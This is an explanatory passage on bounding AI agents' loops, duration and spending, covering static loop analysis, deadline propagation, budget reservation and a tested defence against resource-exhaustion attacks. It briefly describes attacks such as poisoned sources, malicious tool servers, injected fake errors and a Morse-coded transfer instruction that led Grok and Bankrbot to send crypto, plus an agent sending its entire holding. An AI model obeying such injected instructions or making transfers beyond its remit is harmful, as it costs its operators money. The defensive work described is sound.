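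Some repetition is legitimate. A coding agent runs the same test command after every edit, and an agent waiting for a long job checks its status repeatedly. The software can allow for repeated tests by restarting the count whenever the agent changes a file, or by counting only the repeats that return an identical result. Neither method helps with status checks, because a job that is still running returns the same answer each time. A status-checking tool needs its own, higher repeat limit or a time limit.

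Fingerprints also miss loops whose arguments keep changing. In Forcepoint's simulated attack, the poisoned source kept supplying new topics, so the agent had a new query to send each time. Only a ceiling on total calls would have stopped the loop. A repetition check is easy to add alongside that ceiling but can't replace it.

### Loops that a limit does not cover

A limit also fails if the loop runs in code that the counter doesn't cover. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of published agents for this mistake. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. A feedback path is a route through the program from a step's output back to the same step. State-growing actions add to the data that the program carries from one pass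 to the next, such as the message history. Despite the name, many of these loops end if the model produces the right output, but nothing else guarantees that they will.

Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. Part of its code wraps the models of the Chinese company Moonshot so that the rest of the program can call them like any other model. Inside the wrapper is a loop:

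1. The code calls the model and reads its reason for stopping.
2. If the model has asked for a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history.
3. As long as the reason for stopping is a tool call, the code calls the model again with the longer history.

A `break` statement in the code ends only the processing of the current tool calls and leaves the outer loop running. The code has no maximum number of passes and no timeout, so the loop ends only when the model stops making tool calls.

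An ordinary turn limit can miss this loop because the limit is applied outside the agent and counts each use of the wrapper as one model call. Even if a developer set the limit to ten, the wrapper could make hundreds of calls during the first turn.

A limit can also fail because it covers only part of a loop. Hou and colleagues describe an agent with a turn cap whose work goes to an evaluator, which can reject the answer and restart the agent. Each run stays within the cap, but nothing limits the number of runs. An effective limit has to cover the whole loop, including the evaluator's restarts.

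In another confirmed case, NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant retries in a loop whenever the model returns an empty reply. Before each retry, it adds "Respond with a real output." to the history as a user message. If a loop like this runs inside a LangGraph node, the recursion limit counts all its passes as one super-step. LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware*, the JavaScript version of the tool-call ceiling, counts a run's calls from the last human message, so software that inserts its own corrections as human messages could restart the count partway through a request.

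### Searching for uncovered loops with IAL-Scan

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a static analyser, which examines code without running it. It first translates programs written for eight frameworks into a common description of their loops, model calls, tool calls and limits. It then connects these into a graph and looks for cycles, which are groups of steps that can lead back to themselves. For each cycle, it checks whether the steps can reach an action that is costly or grows the state, and whether an effective limit covers the cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

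The researchers ran the analyser on 6,549 repositories of Python agent code. It produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and a language model filtered these down to 74 findings. Two of the researchers then read the code for each finding and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six cases, the code did have effective limits, but in places that were hard for the analyser to trace, such as a counter outside the loop body.

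Retry loops with no limit were the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 failures. Another 16 were loops of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The researchers judged that 65 of the failures could run up API costs.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those searched, which is best read as a minimum. To look for missed cases, the researchers gave the 264 projects with candidates to a coding agent and to a plain language-model prompt, then reviewed the extra alerts and found seven more failures. They did not run this check on the remaining 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

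The language-model filter also makes the result less repeatable, which the precision figure doesn't measure. The static stage found the same 340 candidates each time, but two further runs of the filter kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The list of 68 came from the first run, so later runs could only match it or do worse. Three other models kept between 41 and 54. The specialised tool still did better than general ones. The coding agent found 50 of the 68, used more than thirty times as many tokens per project, and hit the three-minute time limit or an error in 75 projects.

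### What static analysis cannot see

IAL-Scan shows that a program could loop without a limit, but not whether it ever has. Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading the code and did not measure how many calls the programs make in practice. If a loop depends on a malformed reply, how often it runs without stopping might vary widely between models, and with some it might never happen.

The analysis also can't detect whether an agent is making progress. An agent that keeps searching for the same fact in slightly different words may use up its whole allowance without exceeding a valid limit. Hou and colleagues exclude this behaviour from their definition because it isn't visible in the code. They also acknowledge that the tool works poorly on stopping rules that depend on outside systems, a project's own scheduler or the meaning of a model's text.

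IAL-Scan can accept a framework's default as an effective limit even when that default is too high to be sensible. Under LangGraph's default for Python, for example, an agent can spend a lot before it reaches the limit.

The study also excludes malicious tools. Hou and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence the agent through prompts, documents and other ordinary inputs, but cannot alter the tools that the developer trusts. The tool servers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments violate that assumption. An operator might find no fault in the agent's own code and then connect the agent to a server that repeatedly prompts it to make another call. Only a counter that operates while the agent is running can stop these repeated calls.

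## Limits on duration

An agent can stay within a limit on the number of calls and still run for days, because that limit doesn't account for how long each call takes. Time limits catch stalled tools, slow loops and forgotten requests. Operators can apply them to a single call, a request or a session.

### Timeouts, deadlines and session life

A timeout is the longest time one call may take. A deadline is the time by which a whole request must end. A maximum session life is the longest time a conversation or login may stay open, however many requests it contains.

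Programmers also use "deadline" and "timeout" in a slightly different sense. gRPC is a widely used system that lets a program call functions on other machines. gRPC's *Deadlines* defines a deadline as a point in time and a timeout as a length of time, so either can apply to a single call. The deadline is the current time plus the timeout. gRPC sets no deadline by default, so a program can wait for a reply more or less forever.

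A timeout on every call doesn't add up to a useful deadline for the request. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, a study of defences against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allowed each run 400 tool calls of up to 120 seconds each. One after another, those calls could take

400 × 120 = 48,000 seconds

or 13 hours and 20 minutes, without a single timeout. Running tools in parallel helps less than one might expect. Each run also had a limit of 100 model calls, and if each of those led to four tool calls at once, the tools could still take 12,000 seconds. The researchers therefore set a separate deadline of 2,100 seconds (35 minutes) for the run. Leaving aside the time the model needs, that is enough for 17 tool calls of the maximum length in sequence, or for all 400 if they average about five seconds.

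A timeout on tool calls is still useful when the agent has a 35-minute deadline, because without one a single stalled tool could use up all 35 minutes. With a 120-second timeout, the agent gets an error after two minutes and has 33 minutes left to try something else.

A request deadline restarts with each new instruction, so limiting the total time for a series of requests requires a maximum session length. Each request should then end at its own deadline or when the session ends, whichever comes first. If a session has ten minutes left, a new request gets ten minutes instead of 35. An idle timeout, which closes a session after a period without activity, can't replace the session limit because an agent stuck in a loop remains active.

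### Passing the deadline to sub-agents

If every sub-agent gets its own 35-minute timer, the request can run for much longer than 35 minutes. A sub-agent that starts just before the first agent's time runs out can work for another 35 minutes, and so can any sub-agent it starts at the last moment. With a time limit of *D* for each agent and *d* levels of sub-agents, the request can run for almost (*d* + 1)*D*. With three levels of sub-agents and a 35-minute limit, that is almost 2 hours and 20 minutes.

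Deadline propagation prevents this by giving every agent and call a share of the same remaining time:

1. The software fixes an end time when the instruction arrives. A request that starts at 14:00 with 35 minutes has to end at 14:35.
2. At 14:20, the agent starts a sub-agent. Fifteen minutes remain, and the software holds back one of them so that the first agent can use the result. The sub-agent gets 14 minutes.
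3. The sub-agent now has to finish by 14:34, and its own calls get no more than the time it has left. A tool with a 120-second timeout gets the full 120 seconds at 14:25, but only 60 seconds at 14:33.
4. Before each call, the software compares the remaining time with the time that the call usually takes. If a test suite normally takes four minutes, the software doesn't start it at 14:32.

If *τ* is a call's normal timeout, *E* the end time of the agent making the call, *t* the current time and *h* the time held back, the call gets

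min(*τ*, *E* − *t* − *h*)

gRPC is the established model for the first three steps. In its example, a client asks one server for a user's profile and allows two seconds. That server spends half a second on its own work, then asks a billing server for the transaction history and allows the remaining 1.5 seconds. When the two seconds are up, the client stops waiting and reports an error, and the first server cancels its call to the billing server.

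The first server sends the billing server a length of time rather than an end time because their clocks may disagree. If the billing server's clock were a minute fast, an end time two seconds away would seem to have passed already. gRPC propagates deadlines by default in Java and Go, but developers have to enable propagation in C++.

The fourth step matters more for agents than for ordinary web services, because a call that runs out of time can use a lot of resources and return nothing. The software needs a realistic estimate of how long the call will take. If it used the maximum of 120 seconds as the estimate, it would rule out every tool call in the last two minutes, including those that normally finish in one second.

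A timer should use a monotonic clock, which only moves forward, because a computer's ordinary clock can jump when the operating system corrects it. A freeCodeCamp tutorial on building safer agent loops times each model call this way. But a monotonic reading is generally meaningless on another machine or after a reboot. If a request can pause and resume elsewhere, the software has to save the request's end time or remaining time. Otherwise, every restart will give the agent another 35 minutes. In Chen and colleagues' design, attempts to recover from a failure share the original deadline.

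### Elapsed time and working time

A duration limit can count all the time that passes or only the time that agents spend working. Docker's `max_time` counts only working time, adding up the lengths of the agents' turns over a session. Docker's reason is that a session sits idle while the user reads and types. If a two-minute limit counted elapsed time, the first message a user sent after a ten-minute coffee break would end the run immediately.

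The two clocks can also diverge within a single request. Suppose an agent works for four minutes and then asks a person to approve a purchase. The person answers 90 minutes later. Three sub-agents then work in parallel for five minutes, and the first agent spends a minute writing up the result.

| Stage | Elapsed time | Elapsed time, paused for approval | Working time, summed over agents |
|---|---|---|---|
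| First agent works | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Request waits for approval | 90 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| Three sub-agents work in parallel | 5 min | 5 min | 15 min |
| First agent writes up the result | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 100 min | 10 min | 20 min |

A 35-minute deadline measured in elapsed time would expire while the request was waiting for approval. Pausing the clock avoids this, but the end time then has to move later by the length of the wait, and the new time must be sent to any sub-agents still running. The clock should pause only when every branch is waiting, because otherwise one unanswered question would let the other branches run without a time limit. Since a paused request could stay open indefinitely, the approval needs its own expiry time, such as 24 hours.

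Parallel work, by contrast, makes summed working time longer than elapsed time. Twenty sub-agents working in parallel for 35 minutes do 11 hours and 40 minutes of work. A 35-minute limit on summed working time would stop them after 1 minute and 45 seconds. Summed working time is therefore a better guide to cost, while elapsed time measures how long the user has been waiting, so an operator who cares about both needs a limit on each.

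Implementations can differ on what they count as working time. An agent may request approval in the middle of a turn, and a clock that measures whole turns will include the wait. The first agent's turn may also stay open while its sub-agents work, which would add another five minutes to the 20 in the table. Docker doesn't document how `max_time` treats either case. A developer can test the approval case by setting a one-minute limit and leaving a request unanswered for two minutes.

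Docker checks its budgets only between turns, so if a tool hangs forever, the run never reaches the next check and a 15-minute limit never takes effect. The tool needs its own timeout, or a separate program has to shut down the agent.

### What cancellation leaves running

When a deadline passes, the agent software can stop waiting for a reply, but the server may keep working. A gRPC server automatically cancels a call at its deadline, but the server application has to stop any work it started for that call. The gRPC documentation recommends that long-running processes check periodically whether the original call is still active.

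Cancelling open tool calls at the deadline doesn't stop a job that a tool starts in the background. An agent might rent a cloud server, begin rendering a video or submit a large batch of data for processing. The tool call ends within a second, so there is no open call to cancel when the deadline passes. If the agent rented a server at $4 an hour, the operator would still be paying $96 a day for it after the request ended.

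The agent software can record an identifier for every job and ask each provider to cancel its job when the request ends. Giving each job an expiry time at the start is safer, because the job will then end even if the agent software crashes. Similarly, a sub-agent on another machine may lose its connection and never receive a cancellation message, but it can still stop itself if it has a deadline.

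Cancelling a call doesn't undo its charges. A model provider may bill for text that it processed before the connection closed, and a merchant keeps a payment that has gone through. A timeout can also leave the outcome unclear. If a payment call times out after 120 seconds, the merchant may have taken the money but failed to send the confirmation, so the agent could pay twice if it tries again. In Chen and colleagues' design, the gateway keeps the cost of an unresolved call set aside and doesn't send the call again until it has confirmed the outcome.

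### The eleven-day loop

The best-known story about agents running for too long is probably also the least certain. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a company called GetOnStack used four agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and they continued this exchange for eleven days. GetOnStack put the total cost at $47,000. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, identifies the engineer who published the story as Teja Kusireddy and says the system passed every health check, so the problem went unnoticed until someone opened the bill.

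The story should be treated as unconfirmed. It comes from GetOnStack itself, which, as ZenML points out, was promoting a product to prevent such failures. The reported weekly API costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 total $25,658, not $47,000. Okodi attributes the other $21,342 to infrastructure and computing but gives no evidence, while Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes the whole $47,000 as spending on language models.

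Eleven days is 264 hours, so the headline figure works out to about $178 an hour. If the loop's cost was exactly the listed API costs, the rate was about $97 an hour.

Either rate is slow enough to get past a rate limit. Zhu and colleagues found that each pass costs an average of 11 cents in coding work. At that price, $178 an hour is about 27 model calls a minute, which a limit of 60 calls a minute wouldn't block. A rate limit on users' instructions wouldn't have counted the messages between the agents. Timeouts wouldn't have helped either if, as Okodi writes, response times looked normal and no call failed.

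The loop cost $178 an hour, so a 35-minute deadline would have ended it after about $104, and even a 24-hour deadline would have stopped it at about $4,270. The deadline would have had to cover the whole exchange. If each message between the agents had started a new request with a new deadline, the loop could have continued indefinitely. To prevent this, each message has to include the time remaining.

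Most retellings overlook a deadline as a remedy. Okodi and Anhaia recommend step limits, spending limits and checks for repetition. freeCodeCamp's tutorial, which repeats the story without naming a source, builds a cut-off based on turns and tokens. Any of these could have stopped the loop, but a deadline doesn't require a price list or a judgement about whether two messages are similar. A market-research query that is still running after a day has almost certainly gone wrong.

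Deadlines limit losses much less when an agent spends quickly. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case study ran up about $50,000 in under an hour, so at a steady pace it would have spent at least $29,000 before a 35-minute deadline stopped it.

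## Limits on the agent's own running cost

A ceiling on running cost suits an agent that spends quickly, because it limits the money spent, however long that takes. To enforce it, the software has to track what each call costs and, ideally, calculate the most a call could cost before sending it.

### How providers price a call

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Output, the text that a model generates, usually costs several times as much as input. Reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working through a problem before it answers, count as output, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a software vendor's guide. Input read from the cache is cheapest, but storing text in the cache costs more than sending it normally. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists these rates, in dollars per million tokens:

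| Model | Input | Input stored in the cache for five minutes | Input read from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 2.50 |

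The discount for cached text used to be about 90% across Anthropic's models. It is now 95% on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 97.5% on Fable 5.2. Long requests therefore cost less on these models than in the earlier calculations, which priced cached text at a tenth of the input price.

If a call sends *u* tokens of ordinary input, stores *w* tokens in the cache, reads *r* tokens from it and generates *o* tokens of output, then

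cost = *u* × input price + *w* × storage price + *r* × cached price + *o* × output price + tool fees

The tool fees can be significant. Anthropic charges a cent per web search and bills the search results as input tokens. It also hosts agents for 8 cents per hour of running time, not counting time spent waiting for the user. In its example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens (20 cents) and 15,000 output tokens (30 cents). With hosting, the total is 58 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to 42.8 cents.

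Haiku 5.5 has two price bands, so the cost of each call can jump as an agent's context grows. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step. Its 48th call reads 99,000 tokens and its 49th reads 101,000, so without caching the input cost rises from about one cent to five. Cached tokens also count towards the threshold between the bands. Software that applies the lower rate to every call would underestimate the cost of the later ones by a factor of five.

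### Token ceilings and money ceilings

A token ceiling counts every token equally, whatever its price. Suppose a request uses a million tokens: 900,000 come from the cache, 80,000 are new input that the provider stores in the cache, and 20,000 are output. The table shows what this request would cost on five models and how many tokens $2 would buy in the same proportions. The Opus 5 rates come from a separate price list, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*.

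| Model | Cost of the request | Tokens for $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.78 | 1.1 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1.45 | 1.4 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.98 | 2.0 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.49 | 4.1 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.03 | 69 million |

A limit of a million tokens could therefore allow three cents or $1.78 of spending, depending on the model. The mix of token types affects the cost even more. On Fable 5.2, a million tokens cost 20 cents if they all come from the cache and $40 if they are all output.

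A money ceiling caps the bill, but the amount of work it allows depends on the price of tokens. Under a $2 ceiling, an agent that moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 can use 48% more tokens. The extra tokens help an agent that is making progress, but they also let a stuck agent run longer. A stuck agent on Haiku 5.5 could use 69 million tokens before reaching $2, so an agent on a cheap model also needs a call limit or a deadline.

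The same text can also take a different number of tokens on a new model, which may use a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. According to *Claude API Pricing 2026*, a guide by the consultancy MetaCTO, a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on Claude 4.7 and later, compared with 750,000 on earlier models, so the same text would take 35% more tokens. Anthropic's own figures show a similar increase. The definition of its text-editing tool adds 974 tokens on the newer models and 745 on the older ones, a 31% difference. If a token ceiling were just high enough for a job on an older model, the same job on a newer one would reach it about three-quarters of the way through.

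The same change can cancel out a price cut. eesel AI reports that input has cost $5 per million tokens on every Opus model from 4.5 to 5. Opus 5.5 costs $4, or 20% less per token. But an operator moving from Opus 4.6 pays between 5% and 8% more for the same uncached text because it takes more tokens.

A money ceiling also depends on an accurate price list. The LiteLLM gateway skips budget checks for any model with both its prices set to zero, according to its documentation page *Budgets, Rate Limits*. This lets users switch to a free or self-hosted model when their budget runs out, but it also lets a looping agent keep running on that model. A token ceiling would still apply there, so many operators will want both limits.

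### Adding the cost afterwards

The simplest way to enforce a spending limit is to check past spending before each call and add the call's cost to the total after the reply arrives, as LiteLLM documents for its session caps. An agent that makes one call at a time can then exceed the limit by no more than the cost of its last call.

Parallel calls can exceed it by much more. Suppose that the ceiling is $5, the agent has spent $4.90, and it starts twenty calls that will cost $0.60 each. All twenty checks see a total of $4.90, so all twenty calls go ahead. The final total is

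$4.90 + 20 × $0.60 = $16.90

If *n* calls can be in progress at once and each costs up to *c*, the total can exceed the ceiling by up to *nc*. That excess doesn't depend on the ceiling, so if *nc* is $12, the total can still overshoot by up to $12 after the ceiling is lowered from $5 to $4.

liter-llm, a Rust library, offers a "hard" budget mode, but a comment in its source code describes enforcement as "best-effort" when calls run in parallel. Delays in updating the running total also weaken enforcement. By default, Microsoft's TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared record just after each call, so agents in separate processes can briefly work from outdated figures. A stricter setting reads the shared record before every call, which adds a network round trip.

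Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the overshoot with three sub-agents that shared a ceiling of $0.0006. Each made one call costing $0.00023. Without locking, all three passed the check before the first had recorded its cost, and together they spent $0.00069. This happened in all 30 trials. A version that locked the total and reserved money in advance never exceeded the ceiling. The trials were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so they show how the overshoot happens but don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

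Some evidence suggests that it does occur. Khan also catalogued 110 budget problems and related feature requests from GitHub, and attributed 11 of them to delegation among agents. A second rater agreed only moderately with the categories, so the count of 11 is approximate.

### Reserving the cost first

The overshoot disappears if the software sets aside the most that a call could cost before sending it:

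1. The software calculates the maximum cost of the call.
2. It adds this to the money already spent and the money reserved for other calls. If the sum exceeds the ceiling, it refuses the call. Otherwise it records the reservation.
3. It sends the call.
4. When the reply arrives, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost, a step known as settlement.

In the earlier example, the software would have to reserve at least $0.60 for each call. Even one reservation would bring the total to $5.50, which is over the ceiling, so the software would refuse all twenty calls and spending would stay at $4.90. If the agent had spent $3.80, the software would have allowed two calls and refused eighteen.

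Checking the budget and reserving part of it for a call must be a single operation that no other call can interrupt. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs and supervises agents, distinguishes a reservation from a "preflight" check, which rejects a call that would exceed the remaining budget but doesn't reserve any of it. Twenty calls could all pass a preflight check before any had spent anything, even if together they would exceed the budget.

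LiteLLM documents both reserving a call's cost in advance and adding it afterwards. Reservation is on by default for general budgets, but the page on session caps still describes adding the cost afterwards. Neither the budget page nor the session-cap page specifies whether reservation also covers session caps. An operator can find out by setting a low cap and sending several calls at once. When Khan tested LiteLLM in a retry loop with a two-cent ceiling, spending exceeded the ceiling in all 30 runs. That version added costs afterwards, so the result doesn't apply to a deployment where reservation is working.

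LiteLLM lists gaps that remain even with reservation on. It can't price a batch job in advance because the submission contains only a reference to a file of prompts. It also can't reserve money for image and audio services that have no token price. It keeps the running totals in Redis, a fast shared data store, which may restart with an older, lower total. A stricter setting checks the total against the main database and refuses the call if neither source can confirm it.

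A reservation prevents overspending only if it is at least as high as the call's actual cost. *Budget Enforcement*, the documentation for another gateway, Hadrian, claims that reserving an estimated cost, $0.10 by default, prevents overspending even when calls run in parallel. But suppose an agent has spent $4 of a $5 budget and its calls actually cost $0.60 each. The remaining dollar has room for ten reservations, and those ten calls will cost $6, bringing the total to $10.

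### How much to reserve

The output part of a reservation is the maximum reply length multiplied by the output price. The input part is harder to calculate in money than in tokens, because the software doesn't know for certain what is still in the cache. The safe assumption is that the cache has expired and the provider will charge the storage price for the whole context. That price is 1.25 times the normal input rate if the context is stored for five minutes, and twice that rate if it is stored for an hour.

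Suppose that an agent on Opus 5.5 has a context of 200,000 tokens and a maximum reply of 16,000. A reservation that covers the worst case is

200,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 16,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $1.00 + $0.32 = $1.32

The call costs about six cents if the cache is still valid, the agent adds 2,000 tokens and the reply is 500 tokens long. But with a $2 ceiling, the software would refuse this call once the agent had spent more than $0.68. To let the agent spend close to $2, an operator has to set a higher ceiling, shorten the maximum reply or accept some risk of overshooting.

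Khan found that over 5,190 calls, the default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, although the median was 2.5 times. Getting an exact token count from the provider's tokenizer brought the ratio close to 1 but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call.

In a small live test, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a five-cent ceiling. The software allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused the other 18. The average task cost about 0.18 cents, but the software reserved about one cent for each, 5.64 times the actual cost. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more tasks but was slightly less than the reservation for one.

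Software can recover some of this unused money by holding calls until earlier ones settle. In Khan's test with three sub-agents, each reservation was $0.00031, so only one fitted under the $0.0006 ceiling and the software refused the other two. The first call then settled at $0.00023, which left room for a second. If the software had queued the calls, it could have completed two of the three.

TokenOps can instead shorten the next reply until its worst-case cost fits the remaining budget. This works well if the agent only has to summarise what it has found, but a shortened reply may stop partway through a tool call, and the operator still pays for the reply.

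Two kinds of charge can push a call's cost above a reservation based on its text. If the provider runs web searches during a model call, the results add input tokens, so the software has to limit the number of searches and leave room for their results. Khan also argues that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the maximum reply length doesn't cover. This may depend on the provider and the setting. Sending a hard question with a low maximum and checking the output tokens on the bill can show whether it happens.

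### The Bounded Autonomy protocol

Bounded Autonomy, the defence that Chen and colleagues designed, builds a complete accounting system on reservations. It counts tokens, which avoids the uncertainty over cache prices but doesn't fix the bill. A trusted program called the Host divides each request into a fixed set of subtasks. It gives each subtask one allowance of tokens, based on past runs, and the agent can't obtain another by retrying or changing its plan. Every model and tool call passes through a gateway inside the Host, in four stages:

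1. Reservation. The gateway calculates a quote, which is the number of input tokens plus a small margin and the maximum length of the reply. It moves that amount out of the subtask's account and saves a record of the planned call.
2. Dispatch. The gateway records that it is about to send the call, then sends it. If the system crashes, this record shows which calls may already have cost something.
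3. Settlement. The gateway records the tokens that the call actually used, even if the call failed, and returns the rest of the reservation to the subtask's account.
4. Release. The gateway checks the result and any side effects before it passes the result to the agent. The operator still pays for results that the gateway withholds.

At every moment, each token in the request's overall allowance *H* belongs to exactly one of five categories:

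*H* = *S* + *P* + *N* + *U* + *R*

Here *S* is the number of tokens used and settled, *P* the number reserved for calls in progress or with an unknown outcome, *N* the balance of the subtasks' accounts, *U* the part not yet allocated, and *R* a separate pool for recovering from interruptions.

The guarantee also needs every call's actual consumption *c* to be no higher than its quote *q*:

0 ≤ *c* ≤ *q*

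The gateway reserves only tokens that are available. As long as each call uses no more than the gateway reserved for it, none of the five categories can fall below zero, so *S* cannot exceed *H*. If a call uses more than its quote, the gateway ends the request, but the extra tokens have already been used and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why a request needs more credit than it uses

Suppose a subtask makes three calls in sequence, with quotes of 20,000, 24,000 and 28,000 tokens. The calls use only 8,000, 10,000 and 6,000 tokens, or 24,000 in total. But before the third call, the subtask has already used 18,000 tokens and has to reserve another 28,000, so it needs 46,000 tokens of credit to finish.

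Chen and colleagues express this as a formula. For calls *j* = 1 to *m*, the credit needed is the larger of the total consumption and the highest sum of past consumption plus the next quote:

*Y* = max{ *c*₁ + … + *c*ₘ , max over *j* of (*c*₁ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ) }

In the example, the sums for the three calls are 20,000, 32,000 and 46,000. When no call exceeds its quote, the second part of the formula is at least as large as the first, so in practice the quotes determine the credit.

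This table shows the ledger at each step of the example, with an overall allowance of 200,000 tokens and a recovery pool of 20,000. Every row adds up to 200,000.

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Subtask's account | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask receives its allowance | 0 | 0 | 46,000 | 134,000 | 20,000 |
| Gateway reserves the first call | 0 | 20,000 | 26,000 | 134,000 | 20,000 |
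| First call settles | 8,000 | 0 | 38,000 | 134,000 | 20,000 |
| Gateway reserves the second call | 8,000 | 24,000 | 14,000 | 134,000 | 20,000 |
| Second call settles | 18,000 | 0 | 28,000 | 134,000 | 20,000 |
| Gateway reserves the third call | 18,000 | 28,000 | 0 | 134,000 | 20,000 |
| Third call settles | 24,000 | 0 | 22,000 | 134,000 | 20,000 |
| Subtask ends | 24,000 | 0 | 0 | 156,000 | 20,000 |

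An allowance of 30,000 tokens would be too small for the subtask, though it might seem generous to an operator who looked only at past consumption. The first call would leave 22,000 tokens, less than the second call's quote of 24,000, so the gateway would interrupt a job that would have consumed only 24,000 tokens in total. If the agent made all three calls at once, it would need an allowance of 72,000 tokens, the sum of the quotes.

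### Calls with an unknown cost

If a connection is lost, the software may not receive the final cost of a call. In that case, Chen and colleagues' gateway keeps the reservation. *Agent libOS* releases it if it can confirm that the call never started. If it can't confirm this and has no better measurement, it charges the maximum.

*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), a study of when to replace an agent with a fixed program, reports 221 model calls, six of which never received a confirmed cost. The other 215 cost about $0.12 in total. Counting the six at the full amounts reserved for them raised the upper bound on total cost to $0.36, two-thirds of which came from those six calls. The software ended each affected task without a retry. It also refused one task at the start because the reservation of about $0.04 exceeded the initial allowance of $0.025.

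### What the guarantee depends on

Chen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the Host and gateway are secure and that the agent has no other way to reach a model. An access key left in a configuration file would break the guarantee. The model provider must also count input accurately, enforce the maximum reply length and report actual usage. Khan's system relies on similar assumptions about providers. Because it counts money, it also needs prices to stay the same during a session.

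The Host also has to know the subtasks in advance and be able to check independently that each one is complete, for example by looking up an order in the company's database. That is realistic for refunds and bookings but would be much harder for open-ended research or programming, where the agent often discovers the subtasks as it goes.

### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 test tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service in areas such as airlines, retail and telecoms. They used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The baseline agent had the same subtasks, tools, and limits on steps and time, but no token allowances, gateway enforcement or recovery pool.

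Without an attack, the defence made little difference overall. Qwen completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task both with and without the defence. DeepSeek completed 86% of the tasks with the defence and 83% without it. Results for individual areas varied more but are based on few tasks. For example, Qwen's ten-point gain on airline tasks amounts to two tasks out of 20.

The researchers then simulated three attacks, each at four levels of intensity. The first repeatedly inserted 128 KiB of misleading text that stayed in the context. The second added up to 512 KiB of repetitive text to one tool result. The third replaced up to four tool results with false timeout errors and told the agent to try again. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity:

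| Attack | Baseline, tokens per task | With the defence | Reduction | Success rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 43%, compared with 57% for the baseline |
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points below the baseline |
| Error loops | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 48%, compared with 43% for the baseline |

The token ledger may account for little of the large saving on oversized output. The gateway also limits the size of tool results, and the comparison tested all the protections together. A size limit alone might have achieved much of the reduction, and it is far easier to build than the ledger.

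The 5.1% reduction for error loops is weak evidence of how well a ceiling would limit a real runaway agent. The attack injected at most four errors and raised the baseline's consumption by only about 22% over a normal task, so the defence had little extra consumption to prevent. The baseline mostly stopped by itself, whereas an agent that repeats a failing call thousands of times would reach any sensible ceiling.

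The persistent-context result is the least favourable to the defence, which reduced token use but also led to fewer completed tasks. Dividing average token use by the success rate gives about 495,000 tokens per completed task with the defence and 482,000 without it. For error loops, the same calculation favours the defence, at about 432,000 tokens compared with 508,000 without it.

The results for DeepSeek were similar. At the highest intensity, the defence cut consumption by about 74% for oversized output, 14% for persistent context and 8% for error loops, and its success rate was lower than the baseline's under all three attacks. The attacks used fixed text and didn't adapt to the defence, so an attacker who knew the size of each allowance might do more damage. No independent group has yet replicated the results.

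## Limits on the cumulative value of transactions

An agent that can buy things may cost its owner far more in purchases than in computation. Limits on calls and tokens don't cap spending on purchases, because a single tool call can make a payment of any size.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two cases in which agents sent away large sums. In the first, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent its entire holding of about 52 million cryptocurrency tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. In the second, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a Morse-code message that hid a transfer instruction. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet, and Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. Although the first transfer was reportedly a mistake and the second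 was an attack, a $500 ceiling would have blocked both and still allowed the $320 gift.

Operators need to limit the total value of an agent's transactions separately from the cost of running the agent. If one limit covered both, a $2 limit suited to computation would block almost every purchase, while a $300 limit suited to shopping would let an agent stuck in a loop spend $300 on model calls.

### Why a cap on each payment is not enough

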